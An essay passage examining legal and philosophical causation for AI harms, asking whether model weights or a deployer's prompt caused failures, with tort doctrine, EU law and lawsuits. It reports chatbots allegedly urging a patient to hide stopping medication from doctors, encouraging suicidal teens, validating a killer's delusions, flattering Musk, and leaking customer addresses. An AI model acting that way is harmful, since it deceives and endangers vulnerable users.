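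Some old rules fit this view well. A New York court once held that a railway whose sparks had burned down a town was liable only for the first house or houses the sparks ignited, even though the sparks were just as much a cause of the fires in the other houses. The rule protected a young industry from ruinous claims, as its defenders admitted.

Hart and Honoré thought that most limits on liability come from the ordinary concept of a cause. On their account, the voluntary acts and abnormal events that people pick out as causes can also end a causal chain that began earlier. A judge who says that the stranger's attack "broke the chain" would then be applying everyday distinctions rather than inventing a policy.

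The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a stronger link between law and causation. He argues that if justice requires people to answer for the harm they cause, courts need to know what people really cause, and common opinion can be wrong about that. He also holds that causation comes in degrees and weakens along a chain of events. On this view, Julius Caesar's decision to cross the Rubicon may have been necessary for much of what happens today, but its causal contribution is now almost nothing.

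The railway rule shows only that judges sometimes make policy under the name of causation. Moore's view doesn't imply that courts can rank the weights above the prompt. Both act within the same few seconds, so neither is much more remote from the reply, and nobody has found a common unit for their contributions. For Hart and Honoré, whether an event is abnormal depends on a standard of normality, which the engineer and the regulator may not share.

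Legal economists would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if another party caused it. The shop could perhaps prevent the leak by deleting one line of its prompt. But if a thousand shops have the same problem, it may be cheaper for the developer to retrain the model once. The court would compare the cost and effectiveness of each precaution, and would not need to ask which company was the "real" cause.

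### Thin skulls and faulty parts

A person with an unusually thin skull may die from a blow that would only bruise someone else. Under the rule that a defendant takes the victim as he finds him, the attacker is liable for the death, however rare the condition, provided the victim already had it.

This rule doesn't support making the shop pay for the whole leak, even though the shop's prompt set off the model's hidden tendency to share records. The thin-skull rule protects an injured person, who did nothing wrong by having a thin skull and would otherwise bear the loss, whereas the developer made the weakness and sold it. The developer is more like the manufacturer of a bracket with a hidden crack. If a builder hangs a balcony from the bracket and the balcony falls on someone, the manufacturer can't escape liability by saying that the builder takes the bracket as he finds it.

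The rule also applies only if the person who struck the blow did something wrong, and it makes that person pay for consequences that were worse than anyone expected. If the shop wrote an ordinary prompt and had no reason to suspect the model, it may have done nothing wrong, in which case the rule would not apply.

The rule fits better when the weakness is in the user. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. The allegations are unproven. If a court found that the company had wrongfully caused her to stop, OpenAI could not escape liability merely because her condition made the advice more dangerous for her than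 for most people.

### Later acts and freak events

The law treats an abnormal condition that was there from the start differently from an abnormal event that happens later. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man plants a bomb beside a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that it will kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. Lightning then relights it, and the guard dies. Under the usual rules of *superseding cause*, the man did not legally cause the death, even though it would not have happened without him and he expected the guard to die.

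A later human act can also excuse an earlier actor, but only if the later actor is a responsible person who acts voluntarily, without pressure, and from a motive that did not come from the earlier actor. The act must also be highly culpable, not merely careless, usually because the person meant to cause the harm or was reckless about it.

These conditions make it hard for a developer to blame its customers' mistakes. The shop writes its prompt after the developer trains the weights, so the prompt is the natural candidate for a superseding cause. But if the shop left customer records in the prompt by mistake, it was only careless, and the developer remains exposed to liability. Deliberately instructing the model to help strangers find the shop's customers would be a much stronger candidate. The attacker's conduct is a stronger candidate still, which is why the direct-cause test may excuse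 both companies.

The order is reversed when a developer updates a model that a shop is already renting, because the prompt is then the existing condition and the new weights are the later event. The shop could then argue that the update superseded its own mistake, but the argument fails for the same reason if the developer was merely careless. Superseding-cause rules therefore don't systematically favour either the developer or the deployer.

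Suppose the same weights and prompt leak an address in one conversation in 10,000. Nobody could have predicted which one, but the randomness is part of the chatbot's normal operation, and engineers can measure the rate in advance. The leak is therefore more like a brake failure with a known rate than a bolt of lightning, so bad luck is a poor excuse for the developer. The model's own "decision" to share the address is no better as an excuse, because an intervening actor has to be a responsible agent.

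### Liability for the whole loss

Under the traditional rule of *joint and several liability*, if a court holds both companies liable, the injured customer can collect the full $100,000 from either one, but not twice. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. Suppose a court sets the shop's share at 60% and the developer's at 40%, but the developer is bankrupt. The shop still owes the customer $100,000 and can't recover the developer's $40,000.

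This rule suits a joint failure because the customer doesn't have to show how much the weights or the prompt contributed. It also makes the companies, rather than the customer, bear the risk that one of them goes bankrupt. However, it can be hard on a wealthy company. A developer whose model runs in thousands of shops could face a claim for the whole loss each time a shop writes its prompt badly, if the developer was also at fault.

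Many American states have narrowed the rule for this reason. Florida abolished it for most negligence cases in 2006, and since 1986 defendants in California have generally paid only their own share of damages for pain and suffering. Courts that limit liability this way must set each defendant's percentage before they can decide how much the injured person may collect from each. Under the traditional rule, percentages matter mainly afterwards, when the companies divide the payment among themselves.

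Courts usually also hold both parties liable for an overdetermined harm, even though neither passes the but-for test. If two people carelessly start fires that join and burn down a house, neither can avoid liability by pointing out that the other fire would have been enough to destroy it.

Failures to act are an exception. Suppose preventing the leak required both the model to mark suspicious requests and the shop's software to block them. The developer never trained the model to mark them, and the shop never wrote the blocking code. Each company can truthfully say that its precaution alone would not have prevented the leak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly impose no liability in such cases, even where each party had a legal duty to act.

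The customer would then recover nothing because both companies were careless, although she could have recovered in full if just one of them had been. This could matter a good deal for AI, since many safety measures need the model and the surrounding software to work together. But if either precaution would have been enough alone, each omission is a but-for cause, and the companies are jointly liable in the ordinary way.

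### Is a model a component?

Product liability law has long dealt with goods whose parts come from different manufacturers. Under *strict* liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The American component-parts doctrine extends this to suppliers. As the federal court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) summarised the rule, a component maker can be liable in two ways:

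- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The component maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A developer that rents out a model that tends to leak under almost any prompt might be liable for a defective component. If the model leaks only when a shop's prompt instructs it to, the component is probably sound and the shop's design is at fault. Many models will fall between these extremes, so a court would have to decide which prompts a sound model should withstand. The developer could be liable even for a sound model if its engineers helped the shop write the faulty prompt.

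The *Garcia* case concerned Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become deeply attached to one of these characters, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on a language model called LaMDA.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage she had to treat the complaint's factual allegations as true. She ruled that Google would not be a component maker merely because Character Technologies used technology resembling a model that Google had publicly described. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied the specialised computing without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway found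 these allegations sufficient, contrasting them with an earlier case in which a company's collaboration with Saturn on the design of car seats did not count as substantial participation in the car's design. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it".

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product, and that product law does not cover words and ideas. Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about the design included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks and of any way for users to report problems or exclude indecent content.

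This division between design and expression does not match the division between configuration and weights. An age check belongs to the configuration, but a character may stammer to seem nervous because of its training, its prompt or both. Conway treated such mannerisms as design features wherever they came from. The complaint alleged that user-created characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and less on what the user writes, but the ruling did not depend on that allegation.

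Conway also wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which is a but-for claim. She assumed this for the purposes of the motion and did not find that it was true. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*), so the case ended without a trial on whether the app caused Sewell's death.

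### The argument from misuse

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI both trained the model and ran ChatGPT, so neither side needs to separate the weights from the configuration to show which company should pay. The dispute over causation is mainly about what Adam did and the problems he already had.

The family's complaint calls Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", wording that covers foreseeability as well as fault. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint also says that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide.

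OpenAI's November filing opens the relevant passage with "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", Futurism reported. It then says the harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part," by Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company pointed to its terms of service, which prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

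The phrase "in whole or in part" covers two defences. If misuse caused the whole harm, Adam's conduct would be a superseding cause and OpenAI would owe nothing, but if it caused only part of the harm, a court might reduce the damages and still hold the company liable. The first defence is harder to establish. An intervening act excuses an earlier actor only if the person who intervened was responsible, acted voluntarily, and had motives the earlier actor did not supply. Adam was 16, and his parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI also called the use "unforeseeable", which is hard to reconcile with more than 200 flags if the complaint is right about them. The company can answer that, by its own count, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

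According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT. If OpenAI means that he would have died when he did even without ChatGPT, it is denying cause in fact, and the thin-skull rule doesn't answer that denial. But if it means only that he was more vulnerable than most users, his vulnerability does little to protect the company under that rule. OpenAI may not be able to make this argument in every case. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Mathias's parents say he had no history of mental illness.

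The Raines' suit is one of the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which a judge coordinated on 3 February 2026. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that there were twelve cases at the time. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

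### When a user harms someone else

Causation becomes more complicated when the chatbot's user commits a crime. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to put the federal case aside in favour of the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his suicide.

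The ruling was procedural, but the distinction matters for proximate cause. The same conversations could be a but-for cause of both deaths and a proximate cause of only one. A killing is the standard example of an act that breaks the chain of causation, though Soelberg's delusions might keep a court from treating him as a responsible agent. His estate also alleges that the chatbot gave him his motive.

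OpenAI faces similar claims over two mass shootings. In the Florida State University case, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Thirty more plaintiffs sued over a school shooting in Canada in September 2026, as Field (2026) reported in *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind will be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. It also says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict product liability to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service.

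Plaintiffs in these cases don't have to say where in ChatGPT the fault was. In the Wan case, the family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a firm limit that users can't override, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. They argue that a firm limit on medication advice would have saved her. OpenAI could have imposed such a limit through training, a system prompt or a filter, and the family's argument is the same whichever method it might have used.

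### The European directive

European Union legislation has settled some of the questions that American courts are still deciding. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

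Member states have until the same date to pass the necessary national laws. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a country is late, someone injured there generally has to rely on the existing national rules. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

A component under the directive can be intangible, so a model's weights can qualify. A shop that offers a chatbot to the public under its own name would probably count as the manufacturer of the finished product. The attacked customer could sue the shop over a defect in the chatbot as a whole, without showing whether it came from the weights or the prompt. She could also sue the developer if the shop had integrated a defective model into the chatbot and the model had made the chatbot defective. If both are liable, their liability is joint and several.

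The division between model and product matters again when the developer defends itself. A component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A developer would use this defence to argue that its model was sound and the shop's prompt was at fault. The shop has no matching defence against the customer, because it is responsible for the whole product, including its parts. The customer can therefore avoid arguing about whether the model or the prompt was at fault by suing only the shop, which must then settle that question with the developer.

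The directive is also stricter than the American rules about later acts. A manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party's act contributed to the damage, so the shop could not seek a reduction because of the stranger. The customer would still have to prove a causal link between the defect and her injuries. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and a European version of OpenAI's misuse argument would probably rely on that provision.

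If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or a causal link, a court must presume the defect or link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. An injured customer would not have to explain how a neural network produced its reply, which may be impossible.

The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A leaked address alone would not qualify, but injuries from the attack would. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so European courts may face the argument about design and expression that arose in Florida.

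### Duties that don't depend on blame

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides responsibility before anything goes wrong by regulating *general-purpose AI models* separately from *AI systems*. Its preamble describes a model as an essential component of an AI system that becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. This is close to the distinction between weights and product.

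Under the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. A *deployer*, in the Act's narrower sense, is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A shop that builds a chatbot on a rented model and runs it may be both the chatbot's provider and its deployer.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
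| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack |
| Provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants | Manage risks, test the system, make logging and human oversight possible, write instructions for use |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs |
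| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure that people know they are talking to an AI |

The Act phases these duties in over several years. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems rarely apply to an ordinary shop, because a chatbot that answers questions about orders is not normally high-risk. But the shop must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI.

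None of this requires finding which part caused a failure. If the address leaks, one authority can check whether the developer documented its model and gave the shop the information it was due, and another can check whether the shop told people that they were talking to an AI. Either company, both or neither could be in breach, and regulators would not need to run the weights under another prompt to establish this. A developer that never wrote the documentation has broken the law even if its model never leaks anything, while one that met every duty may still have supplied weights that were a but-for cause of the leak.

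The Act does call for some causal judgements. A provider can't reduce systemic risks without estimating what its model tends to cause, but this doesn't require judging what caused a particular event. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. They can establish this without deciding whether the weights or the configuration was responsible.

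The legal boundary between model and system also sometimes differs from the physical one. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A shop that fine-tunes a rented model to move one instruction from its prompt into the weights would use far less than that. It would have changed the model, but its duties would still be those of a company that builds a system.

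The AI Act does not compensate the injured customer, so she would still need to claim under the product liability directive or national law. A breach of the Act may help her claim. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage that the person suffered. She would have to show that the requirement had that purpose. A developer's failure to adopt a copyright policy, for example, would not trigger the presumption for someone whom a stranger attacked at home.

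## When is it sensible to ask whether the model or the product was at fault?

After a shop's chatbot leaks an address, the engineers have to decide what to change, and the managers have to decide whether to keep renting the same model. Both may ask whether the model was at fault, but the engineers want to know why the leak happened at this shop and not at others using the same model, while the managers want to know whether another model would have prevented it.

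### Why this rather than that?

The philosopher Peter Lipton thought that many causal questions contain a comparison of this kind. His *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) discusses an example from Hart and Honoré, in which a man with an ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. The man's wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. Both can be right, because the wife is asking why he is ill now when he is well at other times, while the doctor is asking why he is ill when other people who eat parsnips are not.

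To answer such a question, we need to find a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton compares this to a controlled experiment, where scientists look for what differs between a case where the effect occurs and a similar case where it doesn't.

The explanation of the shop's leak also depends on the comparison, as it did with Mackie's causal field. If forty shops rent the same model and only one shop's chatbot leaks, the customer record in that shop's prompt may explain the difference. If five other models refuse the stranger's request under the same prompt, the model's weights explain why this one didn't. These explanations can both be true of the same leak, so the engineers should look at the prompt and the managers should consider another model.

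Real comparisons usually involve more than one difference. For example, the other thirty-nine shops may also have filters, which would make both the record and the missing filter candidate causes. Lipton acknowledged that a full account would have to cover cases with several differences, but he did not provide one.

He also required a cause to make its effect significantly more likely. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later hits a lorry at a junction. Without the speeding, the car would have reached the junction at a different time, so the speeding is a but-for cause of the crash. But it did not make a crash at that junction any more likely, and most people would not call it a cause. A typing error in a prompt can work in the same way. With the same random seed, the error may lead the software to choose different tokens, so the chatbot leaks an address it would otherwise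 have withheld. If thousands of runs show the same leak rate with and without the error, correcting it would not reduce leaks.

*Causal Contextualism*, by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, gives the full form of a causal claim as "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". The rough test is whether e* would have happened if c* had. Suppose a shop can choose between a model that would tell the stranger the customer's full address, one that would reveal only the town, and one that would refuse. The shop rents the one that reveals only the town. Choosing it rather than the model that refuses caused the stranger to learn the town. Choosing it rather than the model that gives the full address caused the stranger to learn only the town rather than the whole address. That second choice did not cause the stranger to learn the town, since the stranger would have learned it anyway.

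Philosophers disagree about how to interpret causal claims that leave the contrasts unstated. In Schaffer's example, an engineer says that poor road conditions caused a crash, and a detective denies this and says that a drunk driver caused it. Lewis would say that both were causes and that the detective merely finds the driver more worth mentioning. Schaffer objects that people don't deny a truth just because it is irrelevant. Nobody feels inclined to deny that the earth is round when a madman keeps shouting it, but people readily deny that oxygen caused a forest fire. He concludes that the truth of a causal sentence depends partly on the contrasts that context supplies.

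If Schaffer is right, a developer who says "the model didn't cause the leak" and a shop that says "it did" may both be correct. But he admits that we don't yet understand how a context supplies both contrasts. A company's statement after an incident reaches readers who have different questions in mind and may therefore supply different contrasts. Stating the contrast explicitly avoids this problem whichever theory is correct.

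### Fault and the standard of conduct

Asking about fault limits which alternatives the actual conduct can be compared with. *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) describes Schaffer's view that a court asks whether the victim would have had a better outcome if the defendant had acted lawfully. In one example, a lifeguard naps on duty and a boy drowns. Napping caused the death when compared with paying attention, but not when compared with going off to smoke a cigarette. A court would disregard the second comparison because the lifeguard had no right to do that either.

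By the same test, both the model and the configuration may have been at fault for the leak. The model was at fault if the developer should have trained it differently and that would have kept the address private, and the configuration was at fault if the shop should have written a different prompt and that would have done the same.

Tests can show what would have happened under either alternative, but not what the developer or the shop should have done. A contract or the model's documentation sometimes can. If the documentation warns customers to keep personal records out of the prompt until a user has logged in, the shop has broken a clear rule. If the developer advertised that its model never gives personal details to strangers, the model has failed to do what the developer clearly promised.

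### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

We can also know which factor made the difference without knowing which one to change. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views before giving its own. In *Grok* (2025), Willison describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel". Another user reported a run in which Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

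Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and told it to look for sources representing all sides. This was evidence against the obvious explanation that xAI had instructed Grok to consult Musk. His best guess was that the model "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. When he asked whom *one should* support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* adds that Grok did not refer to Musk when someone asked about the best type of mango.

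xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. The company fixed this by editing the prompt. The new line required responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

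Grok's habit of consulting Musk's posts seems to have come mainly from the weights, since nobody had written an instruction to consult him. The configuration contributed too, because the system prompt identified xAI as the model's developer and the search tool let the model find the posts. To learn how much of the habit was peculiar to Grok's weights, someone could give other models the same tool, tell them that a company with an outspoken owner had built them, and ask the same questions.

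xAI repaired a habit of the model by changing the configuration. If we named as the cause whatever is easiest to change, a risk in Woodward's account of causal selection, we would have to blame a prompt that never mentioned Musk. The edit was still a sensible repair. It came four days after Willison's post, and xAI published the new wording so that outsiders could read it. But it may only have masked the habit, like a safety line in the shop's prompt.

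xAI fixed another problem at the same time. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme that the incident of 8 July had produced. As Willison (2025) recorded in a follow-up, xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. Here the harmful content came from retrieved text, and the repair was again a line in the prompt.

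A failure caused by the product can also be one that is better fixed in the model. If shops keep writing careless prompts, each leak comes from a shop's own configuration, but the developer may prevent more of them by training the model to resist such prompts.

### Is safety a property of models?

A 2024 dispute appears to be about whether models can be blamed at all. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their essay was mainly about misuse.

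One of their examples is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that leads the recipient to a malicious web page. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link. A model that writes the email is never shown the page, so it can't distinguish the request from an honest one. To be sure of never helping with phishing, it would have to refuse to write emails.

Their example about biological weapons has the same structure. They argued that information about making pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the pathogen safely and spreading it. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model could be sure it wasn't helping only if it refused all bioengineering questions. For disinformation, they cited research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50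 times as much as false content did. A model that never wrote anything false could still produce accurate summaries that someone else could put in a misleading context.

They concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Against phishing, for example, they recommended email scanners and lists of malicious links. They made exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in an image has consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes may still be worthwhile, because users lose much less than they would if the model refused to write any emails.

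But certainty is a demanding standard. A model that refuses the most obviously dangerous requests may slow some attackers even if it can't stop them all. The argument from missing information also depends on what information the model has. An AI agent that builds the malicious page and then writes the email has both in its context. An attacker could hide the connection by giving the two jobs to different models, but that takes more effort.

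Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe wrote that it sometimes makes sense to carry out safety interventions on the model, that other interventions should target the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either approach are unhelpful.

This dispute is about where to act, and the two sides can agree about causes. Narayanan and Kapoor can recommend an email scanner while accepting that a model's weights helped to produce a phishing email. O'Keefe can agree that the scanner is the better defence and still recommend that developers train models to refuse other requests. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that training models to behave well is not useless, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how often training is the best option.

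Their claim that safety questions need a context is a separate claim about what "safe" means. Someone could accept it, decide which contexts matter most, and still retrain a model.

Their argument extends to some accidents, such as the shop's leak, although they thought it applied less strongly to accidents. A customer checking a delivery and a stranger looking for a victim may type the same question. If the model can't tell them apart, training it to refuse both would make it useless to the customer. A login check outside the model can establish who is asking. It may therefore be the best repair, even though the weights were a but-for cause of the leak and a rival's more cautious model would have prevented it.

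### Upstream and downstream

Safety engineers have long assessed machines in the settings where people use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this *downstream* safety. They use *upstream* safety for work on a general-purpose model before anyone knows how it will be used. They show why use matters with the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it has to limit the force it applies to frail people, who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk may be the maintenance staff, who need a way to turn off its autonomy before they start work.

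Even simple parts are hard to assess out of context. One of the three advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to each wheel or only at the back. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues still want upstream work, because it can help downstream engineers know what to look for. Developers know, for example, that models may do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. Engineers building a self-driving car can turn that general warning into a specific question, such as whether German road signs differ from French ones in ways that would make the car steer dangerously.

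The developer knows that its model tends to share whatever its prompt contains, but only the shop knows that the prompt contains addresses and that anyone can open the chat window. Neither company can foresee the leak from its own information alone, so the best way to prevent it may be for the developer to tell the shop about this tendency before the shop builds anything.

### Where to act

A company that needs to act quickly will usually edit the prompt first, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The cheapest option depends on how many products need the repair. Suppose a login check costs each shop $500 and retraining the model costs its developer $200,000. Retraining is cheaper overall once more than 400 shops need the repair, provided it works as well as the login checks. The login checks also protect only the shops that install them.

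Changing a model's weights usually fixes a fault for more users than changing one business's prompt, but developers can also add configuration that reaches many customers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model trained on examples of correct refusals. xAI also puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy at the start of every system prompt in its API, and filters what users send. When a developer publishes its weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, people who download them can run the model without such prompts and filters. They also don't benefit from retraining unless they install the new version.

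A company can't repair parts of a system it has no access to. A shop that rents a model through an API generally can't change the model's original weights, and the model's developer can't install a login check on the shop's website. Each may therefore recommend a repair that only the other can make.

Repairs also have side effects, and those of retraining reach every customer. A model retrained never to repeat an address would suit the shop but be useless to a courier company. Prompt edits can cause problems too, as the instruction to distrust outside sources about its own behaviour could make Grok 4 worse at telling users what newspapers have reported about it.

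Adding protections in several places may be safest, but only if they can fail independently. Suppose the shop uses a second copy of the model to check replies before customers see them. This changes the configuration, but the check may fail because of the weights, since the copy may also treat sharing an address as acceptable. Engineers call this a *common mode failure*. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models may share weaknesses if their developers trained them on the same data.

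### Who gains from each answer?

A developer that blames the configuration reassures its other customers, avoids the cost of retraining and may escape liability by arguing that it supplied a sound component. Reassurance matters commercially because, as Willison (2025) told the Associated Press, people buying software "don't want surprises like it turning into 'mechaHitler'". A shop that blames the model may recover money from its supplier and does not have to admit to its customers that it wrote a careless prompt.

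A company that controls both the weights and the prompt can still blame a failure on users or an employee. When Grok claimed that Musk would be a better film star than Tom Cruise, Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that the questions seemed straightforward and that Musk did not explain how they were adversarial. In February 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

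Developers can benefit from directing attention to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people still believe safety is a model property because it would be "convenient for everyone" if it were true. Companies could be confident about when to release a model, researchers could apply their technical methods, and it would be clear who was liable. A developer may therefore have reason to treat safety as a property of the model when selling it and to blame something else after an incident. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a model property could also help developers avoid responsibility, though they argue that developers should bear some of the costs of misuse.

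Still, a causal claim can be true even when it serves the interests of whoever makes it. Interests influence which contrast a speaker chooses and which tests a company publishes, but they don't change what would have happened with another prompt or another model. Lipton likewise held that people's interests help determine which cause they select, and that the selection is not arbitrary.

Readers can test a claim made by someone with a stake in where the blame falls by spelling out the contrast it implies, then asking for the comparison the speaker had least reason to publish. If a developer blames a customer's prompt, readers can ask how other models respond to the same prompt. If a shop blames the model, they can ask how the same weights perform in other shops. Musk's remark about adversarial prompting implies that ordinary questions would not have drawn such praise, which anyone could have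 checked by asking some.

### The trouble with root causes

In its account of the July incident, xAI called the code update the "root cause". Accident researchers have criticised that phrase for decades. The psychologist James Reason distinguished the *active failures* of people directly at work, such as a pilot who misreads a dial, from *latent conditions*, such as poor design or missing checks. Designers and managers create these conditions, which may go unnoticed for years until an active failure combines with them.

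Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, went further in his 1998 paper *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argued that serious accidents in well-protected systems need several small failures, none of them enough alone, so there is no single cause to find. He thought naming a root cause satisfies a social need to blame something specific. Sidney Dekker, who writes about human error, similarly argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, because they choose where to look and when to stop.

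Cook's description often fits because of how dangerous machinery is designed. McDermid and colleagues point out that designers try to ensure that no single failure can create a hazard. If they succeed, every accident that still happens has more than one cause.

xAI blamed an employee for the prompt change in February 2025 and an unauthorised edit for the one in May. Both explanations may be true. Together they suggest that one person could change the live prompt without anyone stopping them, which in Reason's terms is a latent condition. Disciplining the employee in February would not have removed that condition.

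These criticisms are a good reason to avoid "*the* root cause" when the phrase implies that nothing else mattered. They apply less strongly to a claim that states a contrast. For example, "The update explains why Grok behaved differently on 8 July than on 6 July" allows for other causes, including the weights and the lack of a check that would have caught the deprecated instructions. Claims about latent conditions also need a contrast. To show that a missing review mattered, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if someone had reviewed the change.

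Dekker is right that investigators choose which comparisons to make, but they do not control the results, which may be unwelcome. For example, xAI could decide to compare Grok with and without the old instructions, but not whether removing them would stop the extremist replies.
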